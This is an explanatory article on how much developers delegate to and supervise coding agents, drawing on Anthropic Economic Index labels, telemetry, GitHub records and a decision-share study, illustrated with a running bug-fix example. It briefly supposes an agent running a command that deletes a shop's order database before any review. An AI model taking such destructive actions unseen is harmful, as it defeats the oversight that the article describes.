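# How much developers delegate to coding agents and how much they supervise them: what the usage data show

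## Where a person can be involved when an agent writes code

A coding agent is an AI system that uses tools to do programming work. It reads a project's files, edits them, runs commands, reads the output, and continues until it finishes or needs something from a person. Well-known examples include Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI), Cursor, Devin and the agent versions of GitHub Copilot. Developers adopted these agents quickly from 2025 onwards. AI companies, code-hosting platforms and academic researchers have since published a good deal of data on how people use them, including how long the agents run, how often users approve or stop their actions, and how many of the resulting changes a person looks at.

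Most readers of these data want to know whether people are dropping out of programming work or only taking part at a different point in it. Answering that requires knowing the possible points, and a small example shows most of them.

### Fixing one bug

Suppose an online shop's staff can export the day's orders to a spreadsheet, but the export crashes whenever a customer's name contains an apostrophe, as in O'Brien. The fix is probably a few lines of code.

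The work starts with a description of the fault, which a person usually types to the agent or writes up as an issue, an entry in the project's list of bugs and requested features. A developer who knows the code might tell the agent to quote the name field with the library's own function and add a test, while one in a hurry might just write "export crashes on O'Brien, please fix". *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents on the code-hosting platform GitHub, notes that more detailed instructions spare the agent some searching. The agent can also start without a request from a person. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes automations that start the agent on a schedule or whenever a new issue appears. If the shop's monitoring software files the crash report as an issue, the agent can begin the repair before anyone at the shop knows about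 the crash.

The developer can next ask for a plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the code and writes a proposal, and in most set-ups it cannot edit the source until the user agrees. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user can accept the plan, rewrite parts of it, or ask the agent to revise it. For the O'Brien bug, the agent might plan to quote apostrophes properly, or it might plan to strip them out, which would stop the crash but misspell customers' names. A developer who reads the plan would catch this mistake in a minute, though many would skip the plan for a fix this small.

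The agent then works in a loop, which Robbes and colleagues describe step by step. A program sends the task to a large language model, the kind of system that generates text for chatbots. The program searches the model's reply for requests to use a tool, such as opening a file or running a command. If the tool is sensitive, the program may ask the user for permission. It then runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again, repeating the process until the model's reply marks the task as complete. Each use of a tool is one *action*, or tool call. The O'Brien fix might take a dozen actions, including a search for the export code, a look at two or three files, an edit, a test run and another edit.

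A *permission prompt* is a request that the user approve one action before it runs. *Auto-approve* means any setting that lets actions run without the user approving each one. These settings vary in how much they allow, and some only delay the user's review of the code. For users who prefer to review changes afterwards in their editor, Anthropic's documentation recommends a setting that lets the agent edit files without asking.

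With the prompts off, a developer can still watch the agent's actions and step in. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes two ways to do this. Pressing the escape key cancels the running action and leaves the agent waiting for instructions. This is an *interruption*, in which a user stops the agent while it is working. The developer can also type a correction ("keep the apostrophe in the name!") without stopping anything, and the agent reads it once the current actions finish. In a *clarification stop*, the agent itself halts to ask the user something, for instance whether to repair last month's exports as well.

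A *turn* is the stretch of agent work between one human message and the agent's next stop, and a *session* is a connected series of turns between one user and the agent. Sources differ on where a turn ends. In Anthropic's usage, the typed correction about the apostrophe falls inside a single turn. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, from a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams, defines a turn as a run of interactions bounded by human input, so the same correction would split the work into two shorter turns.

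In *unattended* use, also called headless use, a script or a single command starts the agent, which then runs with no back-and-forth with a person. Nobody is there to answer a permission prompt, so according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code refuses any action that would need a person's approval, unless someone has allowed it in advance or has set another program to decide. Another option removes the agent's tool for asking questions. The developer has to put anything they want to say about the O'Brien bug into the request and the settings before the run starts.

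The agent normally runs the project's tests, reads the failures, edits the code and repeats. Tests can check code without a person present, but someone has to write them first. If the agent writes the new test for apostrophes, the check is weaker than it looks, because the test and the code can share the same misunderstanding. A careful developer might also create an order for a customer named O'Brien and press the export button.

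Once the tests pass, the agent or the developer makes a commit, a saved set of changes with a short message. Commits usually reach the shared version of the project through a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes submitted for review before it is merged. GitHub's *About pull requests* lists the stages: make a branch (a separate line of work), commit to it, open the request, discuss and review the changes, and merge them. Background agents can do the early stages themselves. According to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, after a developer assigns an issue to Copilot, the agent creates a branch, opens a draft pull request, adds commits as it works, and asks the developer for a review when it finishes.

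The reviewer sees the diff, a line-by-line display of what changed, and can approve it, comment, or request changes. The reviewer may also be an AI agent. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) studies pull requests in which one AI agent contributes code and another reviews it.

Merging is the last step, and its requirements depend on the project. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* lists two common ones, an approving review from another collaborator and a pass on every automated check. Other projects require neither. GitHub's *Incorporating changes from a pull request* also describes an auto-merge option, which merges the change as soon as it meets any requirements the project has set. So a person could act at every step of the O'Brien fix, from crash report to working export, or at none if the project is set up that way, and the changed lines of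 code could be identical in both cases.

### How the products changed

In 2023 the typical AI coding tool was code completion, which suggested the next line or block for the developer to accept or ignore. *Agentic Education* (2026) calls the human in that arrangement the driver, and argues that agents such as Claude Code and Codex turned the driver into a reviewer. The change came in stages. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (February 2025) promised to keep the user "in the loop at every step", and the early product asked before every file edit and every command. This was safe but tedious, and as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges, users couldn't start a large task and walk away. Meanwhile, GitHub was building an agent that would let them do so. *Copilot coding agent is now generally available* (2025) describes an agent that works in the background in its own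 environment and returns a pull request. GitHub said that, at least at launch, a person also had to give approval before the agent's pull requests could trigger the project's automated build and deployment workflows. By 2026 background work had become a standard offering. In *Meet the new Cursor*, Truell and Asif describe fleets of agents working autonomously as the next era of software development. Claude Code's interactive sessions now start by default in an auto mode, where an automated check replaces most permission prompts. Claude Code can also run on remote machines, so that, in Anthropic's example, it keeps working after the user has closed the laptop. The older forms remain in use. Copilot alone now covers completion, an agent inside the editor and an agent in the background, so knowing that a developer uses Copilot reveals little about how closely they watch it.

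### Three things called autonomy

Writers on coding agents tend to say that "autonomy" is growing. In the usage data, the word covers how long the agent runs, who makes the decisions, and whether anyone checks the result.

The different ways a person can be involved are easy to confuse. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), one of the main sources of usage figures, explains in a footnote that it uses "autonomy" informally to mean the degree to which an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight. Direction means making decisions and oversight means checking, and the definition covers both. The study's most prominent measure is the duration of a turn, which measures neither, and Anthropic calls it an imperfect proxy. A more capable model may do the same work faster, and helper agents working in parallel also shorten a turn, while more ambitious tasks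 lengthen it.

Scales of autonomy have a related weakness, because each level combines several things that need not change together. At level 4 of the scale in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), the agent plans, implements, tests and submits changes without step-by-step approval, and the person reviews the finished outcome. Osmani's scale in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (2026) runs from suggestions, through actions that the user approves, to whole tasks and goals that the user hands over, with checking relying more on tests and other evidence at higher levels. Osmani also complains, fairly, that most arguments about autonomy confuse how far one agent may go with how many agents a person can coordinate, but the scales have this weakness even when there is only one agent.

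An agent's turn can get longer or shorter without any change in how much the developer delegates or supervises. In the O'Brien bug example, if the shop's test suite took twenty minutes to run instead of twenty seconds, the agent's turn would be much longer, but the developer would have handed over the same work and would read the same diff at the end. A faster model would shorten the turn, also without changing what the developer delegates or reviews.

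Who makes the decisions can change while the other two stay about the same. The developer who dictated the repair and the one who wrote "please fix" both read the diff, and both agents run for a few minutes, though the second perhaps runs slightly longer because it has to find the fault. But the second developer let the agent choose between quoting the apostrophe and deleting it.

Two developers might also write the same request, use the same settings and get the same run. One reads the changed lines and tries an export before merging, while the other merges after seeing that the tests have passed. The runs are equally long and the agent decides as much in one as in the other, but only the first developer is likely to notice that Mrs O'Brien has become Mrs OBrien.

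The data are hardest to interpret when a developer who used to approve each of the agent's twelve actions turns the prompts off and reads the diff carefully at the end. Approvals drop from twelve to zero, but the finished code may get more attention than before, since a person can click through twelve prompts without reading any of them. However, the developer loses the chance to reject a command before it runs. The diff shows the changes to the code but not the commands the agent ran, so if one of them deleted the shop's order database, the review comes too late to prevent it.

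### Four kinds of evidence

Researchers mostly learn about these matters from four kinds of evidence, and each covers a different stretch of the path from request to merge.

The richest record of a session is its transcript, which holds the messages, the actions and their results. Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of transcripts, and privacy rules often forbid it, so a company has a language model label them, for example by whether the user or the agent settled on an approach, and publishes only totals. Anthropic used this general approach in a privacy-preserving analysis of about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. Labelled transcripts are the best evidence on decisions because the labeller can read the request and the replies. It could, for example, distinguish the developer who dictated the O'Brien repair from the one who did not. But the labels are a model's judgements, and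 the transcript does not include reviews done after the session, on GitHub or in a colleague's editor.

Telemetry is the usage data that a software product collects automatically, consisting of counts, times and settings, and mostly leaving out the text. According to Anthropic's documentation, the records that Claude Code can export to an organisation using it include the start of each session, each action and how long an action waited for permission. They leave out the text of the user's requests unless somebody turns that on. Anthropic says the log also gives the outcome of every permission decision and its source, which may be a settings file, an automatic script or the user. For the O'Brien fix, an analyst might find eleven actions that the settings allowed and one that the user approved after four seconds. The analyst cannot know whether the user read the command before approving it.

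Public repository records begin roughly where the session ends. They comprise the commits, pull requests, comments, reviews and merges that anyone can look up on a platform such as GitHub. Code completion leaves no trace there, as Robbes and colleagues observe, but agents often do, such as instruction files in the project, a line in the commit naming the agent as co-author, or an account of the agent's own. An *agent-authored pull request* is one that carries a public sign that a coding agent wrote it or helped to write it. Users can turn off many of these signs. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) therefore counts pull requests as human-authored if no agent left *detectable* traces, a group that may well include agents' work with the label removed. The records also don't establish who checked the code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb warn that a pull request with an AI author and an AI reviewer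 may also have had a human review that their data do not contain. Nor do the records show the session itself, so the O'Brien fix can look the same on GitHub whether the developer approved twelve actions or was asleep while the agent took them. Some researchers address this by combining two sources. Jellyfish Research links Claude Code telemetry with GitHub records, which makes it possible to compare what happened in a session with what became of the code.

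In surveys and interviews, developers can report things that logs don't record, such as trying the export by hand or reading the diff in their own editor before the commit. They can also explain why they stopped approving each action, which a count of approvals can't show. As with other self-reports, the weakness is that people describe their habits from memory and in their own terms. A developer who says "I review everything the agent writes" may mean that they read every line or only that they glance at the file names.

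## Directive or collaborative: the Anthropic Economic Index labels

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports, begun in early 2025, on what people use Anthropic's Claude models for. Each conversation gets a label from one of two groups: *automation*, where the AI does the task, and *augmentation*, where the AI and the person work on it together. The automation share, which would be expected to rise if people were dropping out of programming work, has risen between some samples and fallen between others. Most of the headline shares cover all uses of Claude, so they are only indirect evidence about coding agents.

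### How a conversation gets its label

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method that the later reports build on. The study sampled one million conversations from 16 to 23 December 2024 on the Free and Pro plans of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. The sample excludes business accounts. A privacy tool called Clio used a Claude model to answer questions about each conversation and released only totals.

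The analysis removed conversations judged to be ones that could not involve an occupational task. It then matched each remaining conversation to a task in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database with nearly 20,000 task descriptions, such as modifying software to correct errors. That list is too long for a single prompt, so the model chose among 12 broad headings, then among narrower ones, and finally picked a task. Separately, the model decided which of five types of interaction best described the conversation. Clio suppressed any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five user accounts.

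Human raters checked 150 of the type labels and judged 90.7% of them the best choice. They used conversations on which users had sent feedback, because Anthropic's privacy policy lets its researchers read those. Handa and colleagues accept that these conversations probably differ from ordinary ones. Errors in both directions mostly cancel out in a total, but the shares would shift if the model chose one type too often, and 150 cases are too few to detect a small bias.

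### The five types

Two of the types count as automation and three as augmentation. The examples below apply them to the O'Brien bug.

| Type | Group | Meaning | Coding example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | The user hands over a complete task with minimal further exchange | "Fix the export crash on names with apostrophes", after which the user takes the code |
| Feedback loop | Automation | The AI does the task, guided by feedback from the environment | The user runs the new code, pastes in the error, runs the next version and pastes in the next error |
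| Task iteration | Augmentation | The user and the AI refine the work together | "Good, but keep the apostrophe, and put this in its own function" |
| Learning | Augmentation | The user wants knowledge or an explanation | "Why does an apostrophe break this export?" |
| Validation | Augmentation | The user asks the AI to check or improve the user's own work | A developer writes the fix and asks whether it misses any names |

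The types are spread unevenly across kinds of work. In the first sample, Handa and colleagues found that most directive conversations involved writing and other content, such as business emails and geometry homework. The vast majority of feedback loops were coding and debugging. Task iteration often meant building web pages, and validation, the smallest type, was almost entirely about translations. A rise in the overall directive share may therefore be due more to writing tasks such as email than to a change in how programmers work.

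### The shares from December 2024 to February 2026

Later reports repeated the exercise on new samples. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) added traffic from Anthropic's API, which other software uses to send requests to Claude. Anthropic published further rounds in January and March 2026. It also ran a separate study of coding alone, *AI's impact on software development*, published in April 2025. The table lists the figures by sample date. A dash marks a figure missing from the reports' text.

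| Sample | Product | Uses covered | Automation | Augmentation | Directive only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Claude.ai | All | 43% | 57% | 27% |
| April 2025 | Claude.ai | Coding | 49% | 51% | 27.5% |
| April 2025 | Claude Code | Coding | 79% | 21% | 43.8% |
| August 2025 | Claude.ai | All | 49% | 47% | 39% |
| August 2025 | API | All | 77% | 12% | – |
| November 2025 | Claude.ai | All | 45% | 52% | 32% |
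| November 2025 | API | All | about 75% | – | 64% |
| February 2026 | Claude.ai | All | 44% | 53% | – |

The later reports restate the first row as 41% automation and 56% augmentation, leaving 3% for conversations that fit none of the five types. They also date the row to January 2025, although the conversations are from December 2024.

The August 2025 sample was the first in which automation overtook augmentation. Appel and colleagues suggest that directive use rose from 27% to 39% because better models needed fewer follow-ups or because users had learned to trust them with whole tasks, though the user base may also have changed. The model that assigned the labels had changed too. When they reran the August data with the older labeller, the automation share was 45% instead of 49%, a rise of four points rather than eight from the restated 41% for the first sample. The increase in directive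 conversations was probably real, since it appeared across a wide range of occupations, but about half of the apparent growth in automation may have come from the new labeller.

Three months later augmentation was ahead again, by 52% to 45%. Anthropic suggested that new features, such as file creation and a memory that lasts between conversations, had encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively, and concluded that the August spike had overstated a slower trend towards automation. Anthropic had also switched labellers again for this sample. It describes the effects of such switches as modest, which they are, but the automation share fell by only four points, as much as the choice of labeller had moved it in August. The switch might therefore explain that fall, though the seven-point fall in directive conversations is harder to explain this way.

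For February 2026, Anthropic's text mentions only a slight increase in augmentation. The trade publication PPC Land puts augmentation at 53%, and a third-party summary, Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), puts automation at 44%. Each figure is one percentage point from its November level. Over the whole period, automation in chat rose by a few points and then partly fell back, a much less dramatic change than people described in September 2025.

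In its June 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) gave no new overall split between directive and collaborative use. It explained that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, because more and more Claude sessions consist of long-running agent tasks. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's page for the Index still listed 26 June as the date of its last update.

### Coding alone, and the person in the feedback loop

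Only the April 2025 study looks at coding alone. Anthropic sampled 500,000 interactions from 6 to 13 April, half from Claude.ai and half from Claude Code. It used a Claude model to pick out the coding conversations on Claude.ai. Automation made up 79% of the Claude Code sample and 49% of the Claude.ai sample. All three augmentation types were less common on Claude Code.

Some of this gap reflects how people choose between the two products. A developer will probably use chat to understand a bug and the agent to fix it. The sample also dates from about two months after Claude Code's launch, excludes Team and Enterprise customers, and, according to Anthropic, probably consists of early adopters. The models and the product have changed a great deal since then, so the figure can't describe current practice.

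The larger problem is the classification of feedback loops, which made up 35.8% of the Claude Code sample and 21.3% of the coding conversations in chat. They count as automation because the AI writes the code, but the person may be busy throughout, running each version and reporting what failed. If feedback loops counted as augmentation instead, the automation share would drop from 79% to about 44% on Claude Code and from 49% to about 28% in chat. Claude Code would still be the more automated product, but most of its conversations would no longer count as automation.

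The combined automation figure can mislead, as a comparison in the same study shows. Within Claude.ai, coding ranked as more automated than other uses because feedback loops were 18.3 points more common, even though directive conversations, in which users hand over a whole task and leave it at that, were 11.2 points less common. Anthropic concluded that AI-assisted coding at the time required a lot of human review and iteration, even where Claude did most of the work. It also wrote that the feedback loop differs in kind from traditional automation and that the framework would probably need extending to cover agents.

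Developers in a feedback loop do different kinds of work. Some only copy an error from one window, paste it into another and wait. Others run the repaired export, notice that Mrs O'Brien's name has lost its apostrophe, and report that. The first job requires no judgement, and a coding agent that runs the tests and reads the failures itself makes it unnecessary. The conversation is then labelled directive instead of feedback loop, even though the developer makes as many decisions as before. The label is the same when an agent replaces the second developer's loop, but then nobody may notice the missing apostrophe until a customer complains.

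It is also unclear how the labeller classifies sessions in which the agent finds its own errors. The short definition, task completion guided by environmental feedback, would fit a session in which Claude Code ran the tests, read the failures and fixed them with nobody watching. But Anthropic's explanation of the term in the April 2025 study mentions human validation and gives the example of a user sending errors back. If the labeller sometimes applied the short definition, part of the 35.8% involved less human work than the explanation implies.

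The boundary between the feedback loop and task iteration has also blurred. The first report illustrated task iteration with a user who asks for a marketing strategy and then for more concrete metrics. In June 2026, Anthropic illustrated the feedback loop with a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. Both look like a request followed by a revision to taste, yet task iteration counts as augmentation and the feedback loop as automation. The labeller's instructions may have changed in the same way, or only the published example may have, so a reader can't safely assume that "automation" in 2026 covers the same conversations as it did in 2024.

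Unlike Anthropic, *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) counts feedback loops as augmentation, describing them as cases where people iteratively refine the AI's output. It reports 78.7% augmentation and 21.3% automation. These figures come from 3,364 task-level patterns in the Index data rather than a sample of conversations, so they aren't comparable with the headline shares. The paper's conclusion that people overwhelmingly use AI to enhance human work depends in large part on this classification, because feedback loops are the largest type in its count, at 32.5%. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) keeps Anthropic's grouping and gives each occupational task whichever of the two labels has the larger share. One task in its data, with 48.23% augmentation and 47.87% automation, becomes an augmentation task. Economists need such simplifications for their models, but anyone who later sees the label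 without the percentages will assume a much clearer difference than the conversations contain.

### Coding moves out of the chat window

Another weakness of the chat series as evidence about programmers is that they have been leaving chat. Anthropic reports that computing tasks, which are mostly coding, fell from 40% of Claude.ai conversations in March 2025 to 34% in November. Their share on the API rose from 44% in August to 46% in November. By March 2026, Anthropic said coding was still moving from collaborative use in chat to more automated workflows on the API, where Claude Code now accounted for a large share of the sampled traffic.

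Such a move can lower the directive share in chat even if nobody delegates less. Suppose that 40 of 100 chat conversations are directive, and that 10 of those 40 are coding tasks. If the 10 coding tasks move to Claude Code, 30 of the remaining 90 conversations are directive, and the directive share in chat falls from 40% to 33%. This fall is a *composition effect*, a change in an average that comes from a change in what goes into it. The developers who moved probably delegate more than before, since an agent can do more with one request.

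The migration of coding work away from Claude.ai could explain only part of the return to augmentation in November 2025. Computing tasks' share of Claude.ai use fell by about three percentage points between August and November. Even if every coding conversation that left had been directive, that would have lowered the directive share by about three points, and it fell by seven. The migration could have had a larger effect only if new users brought coding work that was less directive, so that the three-point fall understated how much coding had left. Anthropic also found the shift towards augmentation in many occupational groups, including ones with little coding.

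The choice of product seems to matter even when the work is similar. For its June 2026 report, Anthropic compared sessions that produced a blog post or an article. The median conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, while the median Claude Code session contained one human prompt. The comparison covers writing, not programming, and people who write blog posts in a coding tool may have unusual habits. Still, it suggests that work can change from collaborative to directive when it moves from chat or Cowork to Claude Code, and that a data series limited to chat will miss the change.

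In February 2026, Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier iterated with Claude more than newer users did and gave fewer directive instructions. It had previously supposed that experienced users would automate more. Anthropic warns that early adopters may have been different from the start, and that people who gave up on Claude are missing from the data. The result counts against the idea that everybody moves towards full delegation as they get used to the tool, but the comparison covers all uses, so it doesn't establish whether the pattern holds for programming.

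### Why the API shares are hard to compare

Even if coding is moving to the API, the API shares may not be a better guide to how much developers delegate. In August 2025, automation made up 77% of API use, against 49% in chat. Appel and colleagues attribute the gap to the way businesses build Claude into their own software, where a program supplies the context, Claude does the task, and the result goes straight to another program or to a customer. Such a system may have no person for Claude to collaborate with.

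Part of the gap, however, comes from the unit of measurement. A chat record covers a whole conversation, while an API record covers one prompt and one response, sometimes from the middle of a session. According to Anthropic, its data do not link an API request to earlier ones. A model that labels one exchange out of twenty has little chance of finding back-and-forth in it, so the method favours the directive label. The problem is worse for coding agents, which query the model again after each action. A developer who spent half an hour refining the O'Brien fix with Claude Code could leave dozens of records, most of which might look like a machine carrying out an order.

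In March 2026, Anthropic reported that the automation share on the API had fallen sharply since November, though the same report described coding as moving to more automated workflows there. It also said that Claude Code splits a job into smaller requests, which the Index labels as distinct tasks, but it used this to explain why API use had not become concentrated in fewer tasks, not why automation had fallen. PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified. That is plausible, given how much of the traffic Claude Code had come to supply, but developers may also have been steering the agent more closely, and the API shares alone cannot show which explanation is right.

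### What happens after the conversation

Every label in the Index describes a single conversation or, on the API, a single exchange. Handa and colleagues could not see whether users copied the code into a project, checked it against other sources or only took an idea from it. They thought the true share of augmentation might exceed 57% if edits made outside the chat window were counted. Similarly, Anthropic says the study of software development covers what developers delegate to the AI but not how they then use the code.

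Labels for single conversations also don't show how people divide up their work. One developer might plan the O'Brien repair alone, then open three short conversations for a function, a test and the commit message. The Index would record three directive conversations, although the developer made every important choice. If the developer did the same work in one long conversation, adjusting the result along the way, the Index would record one case of task iteration. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that automating a simple task can still enhance human capabilities within a larger workflow that a person directs. The shares also count a ten-second question and a two-hour agent session as one conversation each, so 79% of conversations may be more or less than 79% of the work.

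Anthropic added a separate rating of autonomy, on a scale from 1 to 5, because the automation label does not measure how many decisions the AI makes. Anthropic's example is a request to translate a paragraph into French, which is highly automated but leaves the AI little to decide. A similar request in programming would be to rename a function in forty files.

Developers can also closely supervise work that is labelled directive. In April 2025 Claude Code still normally asked for permission before each edit and command. A developer could hand over the O'Brien bug in one sentence, then check every action and every changed line, and Anthropic's directive label would still fit the conversation.

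## Who makes the decisions in a coding session

The directive label identifies conversations in which the user handed over a whole task, but it doesn't measure how many decisions were handed over with it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) tries to count those decisions. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and excludes unattended runs. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions in a session but about 20% of the execution decisions, and Claude made the rest.

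### How the classifier divides the decisions

A Claude model, not a researcher, read the transcripts and listed every meaningful decision in each session. It classed each decision as planning (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) or execution (which files to change, what code to write and in what language, and which commands to run). It then judged whether the user or Claude had made each decision.

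Each session gets two numbers: the user's share of planning decisions and the user's share of execution decisions. The published figures average these shares across sessions, so a session with three planning decisions counts as much as one with thirty.

Anthropic concludes that people decide what to build and the agent decides how. Part of this result follows from the definitions. A session starts with a request, so the user nearly always gets credit for at least one planning decision. Claude writes the code, so it nearly always gets credit for most of the execution. A less predictable result is that Claude made 30% of the planning decisions, choosing the approach, the scope of the job or the standard for finished work.

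### One session, counted several ways

An invented session illustrates how the shares arise. A developer at the online shop tells Claude Code that the order export crashes on names like O'Brien and that the fix must keep the apostrophe. Claude finds that the export code builds each row by hand. It offers to patch that code or switch to a standard spreadsheet library, and recommends the library. The developer replies "yes, do that". Claude makes the switch and also repairs the address column, which has the same fault, but leaves a similar export of customer records alone. The developer then asks Claude to handle names with commas and, in a last prompt, to put the new test in the existing test file. The session has four prompts, about as many as a typical session in the study.

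A classifier might list these decisions:

| Decision | Kind | Credited to |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the crash | Planning | User |
| Keep the apostrophe | Planning | User |
| Switch to the library | Planning | User |
| Make names with commas work too | Planning | User |
| Repair the address column as well | Planning | Claude |
| Leave the customer export alone | Planning | Claude |
| Which file to edit | Execution | Claude |
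| Which library function to call | Execution | Claude |
| What the new test contains | Execution | Claude |
| Which command runs the tests | Execution | Claude |
| Where the new test goes | Execution | User |

The user made four of the six planning decisions (67%) and one of the five execution decisions (20%), which is close to the study's averages.

Another classifier could credit the choice of library to Claude, because the developer only accepted it after Claude had proposed it. The developer's share of planning decisions would then fall to three in six, or 50%. The classifier might also count the crash, the apostrophe and the commas as a single requirement, that the export should handle names properly. With both changes, the developer would have made one planning decision out of four, or 25%.

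The line between planning and execution can shift just as easily. Choosing a library could count as choosing an approach or as choosing what code to write. If it counts as execution and is still credited to the user, the user's share of planning becomes 60% and their share of execution rises to 33%. If the classifier instead splits the contents of the test into five small choices, the user's share of execution drops from 20% to 11%.

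If the model tends to split code into many small choices and lump requirements together, both averages will understate the user's share. The shares also treat all decisions as equally important, though keeping the apostrophe in her name matters much more to Mrs O'Brien than where the test goes. Comparisons between groups of sessions are more reliable than the percentages themselves, if the model counts decisions the same way in each group.

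### Accepting a choice and making one

Who gets credit for the library matters because the plan-first workflow recommended in Anthropic's *best practices* can likewise end with the user approving an approach that Claude devised. One developer might compare both repairs for ten minutes before typing "yes, do that", while another might type it after reading only the recommendation. The two transcripts would be identical, so a classifier that uses only the text cannot distinguish a considered decision from a reflexive one.

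A classifier may also make the opposite error and credit Claude with a decision that a person had already made. For example, a developer may have written a rule months earlier that all exports must use the standard library. When Claude Code loads background material about the project at the start of a session, that material might include the rule, and Claude may follow it without discussion. Some planning also happens at a whiteboard or in a conversation with a colleague and reaches the transcript only as a short instruction.

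### Checks on the labels

When Anthropic compared some of its labels with telemetry, more than 90% of the sessions that the model had labelled as creating or modifying code showed code changes. This is good evidence that the model can recognise the kind of work in a session. But telemetry doesn't record whose idea a change was, so Anthropic can't use it to check the decision shares directly.

Anthropic also reports that its classifiers agreed with a strong reference model on the majority of sessions. "The majority" could mean 55% or 95%, which would justify very different levels of confidence. Even close agreement wouldn't prove the labels correct, because both models may make the same mistake, such as giving the user credit for every "yes".

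Anthropic has no human ground truth for these shares. It says Claude Code sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to provide one. That is plausible for the longest sessions, but a person could read the O'Brien session and list its decisions. If several people did this for a few hundred short sessions, their disagreements would at least show how much the shares depend on who reads the session.

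Outsiders could attempt this because Anthropic has published the full text of its classifiers' instructions, and its worked examples come largely from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding-agent sessions. However, Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) warns that public datasets skew towards casual use. It also acknowledges that a few labs hold most data on real use, and that their published analyses often answer their own questions. In a pilot earlier in 2026, three outside research groups designed their own studies of Claude usage, though Anthropic ran the data collection.

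### What one prompt sets off

The study's other measure is the number of actions Claude takes after each prompt, which can be counted without judging who decided what. Claude averaged about ten actions per prompt and wrote about 2,400 words of output per turn. In about 2% of sessions it averaged more than 100 actions per prompt, and in about one in 2,300 it averaged more than 500.

Claude took more actions per prompt in sessions where it made more of the decisions. Each prompt led to about 16 actions when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions. This gives the classifier some support, since an agent with more freedom would be expected to do more before returning to the user. But the support is limited because the classifier reads the whole transcript, and a long run of actions might itself cause it to label Claude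 as the one in charge.

Claude took about eight actions per prompt even for users who dictated nearly all of the execution. When a developer specifies the exact line to change, Claude still has to open the file, make the edit, run the tests and read the result. The number of actions therefore measures how much manual work a developer avoids, and only loosely how much they leave to the agent's judgement.

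### Experts get more work from each prompt

Anthropic had a model rate each user's apparent expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating was based on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct them. It measures expertise in the task at hand, so a senior engineer asking a first question about Rust counts as a beginner, while an accountant who has never written Python can count as an expert on a Python script for reconciling accounts.

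In a typical novice session, each prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in a typical expert session. This is probably because experts put more of the planning into each request, so Claude can do more before it needs another one. A developer who specifies the library, the apostrophe and the comma at the start has made the same choices as one who brings them up over three prompts. The agent takes more actions per prompt when the choices are all specified at the start, but it has no more freedom.

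Much of the gap has causes other than expertise. Anthropic ran a regression that held constant the kind of work, the value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model family. With these controls, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions, compared with an unadjusted rise of 140%, from five to 12. The expertise rating also depends on how people write. A developer who knows the export code well but types "export crashes on O'Brien, please fix" may look like a novice, and the small job will probably need few actions.

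Sessions with more expert users also had better results. The study's strictest measure, verified success, requires a model to judge that the user achieved the goal and to find hard evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's explicit confirmation. With the type and value of the work held constant, 15% of novice sessions reached verified success, compared with 28–33% of sessions rated intermediate or higher. Most of the difference was between novice and intermediate. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novice sessions ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5–7% of the others.

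A background in software made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. For at least partial success, the figures were 89% and 88%. These comparisons cover only the roughly 70% of sessions in which an occupation could be inferred.

Knowledge of the subject was associated with twice the rate of verified success, which suggests that users' planning decisions are more than a formality. But the comparison doesn't prove that the knowledge caused the success. Experts may choose problems that suit the agent in ways the controls miss, and the model rates both expertise and success from the same transcript, so an orderly conversation may improve both scores. Anthropic suggests that if the advantage of expertise shrinks over time, the models may be starting to supply the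 judgement that users now bring.

### A seven-month average during a change in the work

The 70% and 20% figures are both averages over the whole seven months, so they don't show whether the users' share of planning rose, fell or held steady.

The work changed a good deal in that time. A model sorted each session into one of nine kinds of work according to its purpose.

| Kind of work | October 2025 | April 2026 |
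|---|---|---|
| Fixing broken code | 33% | 19% |
| Operating software, such as deploying and monitoring it | 14% | 21% |
| Writing documents and analysing data | about 10% | about 20% |

The fall in fixing has several possible explanations. The models may have written code with fewer bugs. Claude may also have fixed more of its own bugs within sessions that count as building something new. In that case, people no longer open separate sessions to report those bugs, and human involvement has fallen in a way that the decision shares don't show. New users may also have brought different work, since management, sales and legal occupations were the fastest-growing groups outside software.

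A change in the mix of sessions can also move the average by itself. Suppose users always made 60% of the planning decisions in fixing sessions and 75% in all others. If fixing fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, the overall average would rise from 70% to 72%, although nobody had changed how they worked. This effect is small, but it means that even a monthly series of decision shares would need a breakdown by kind of work.

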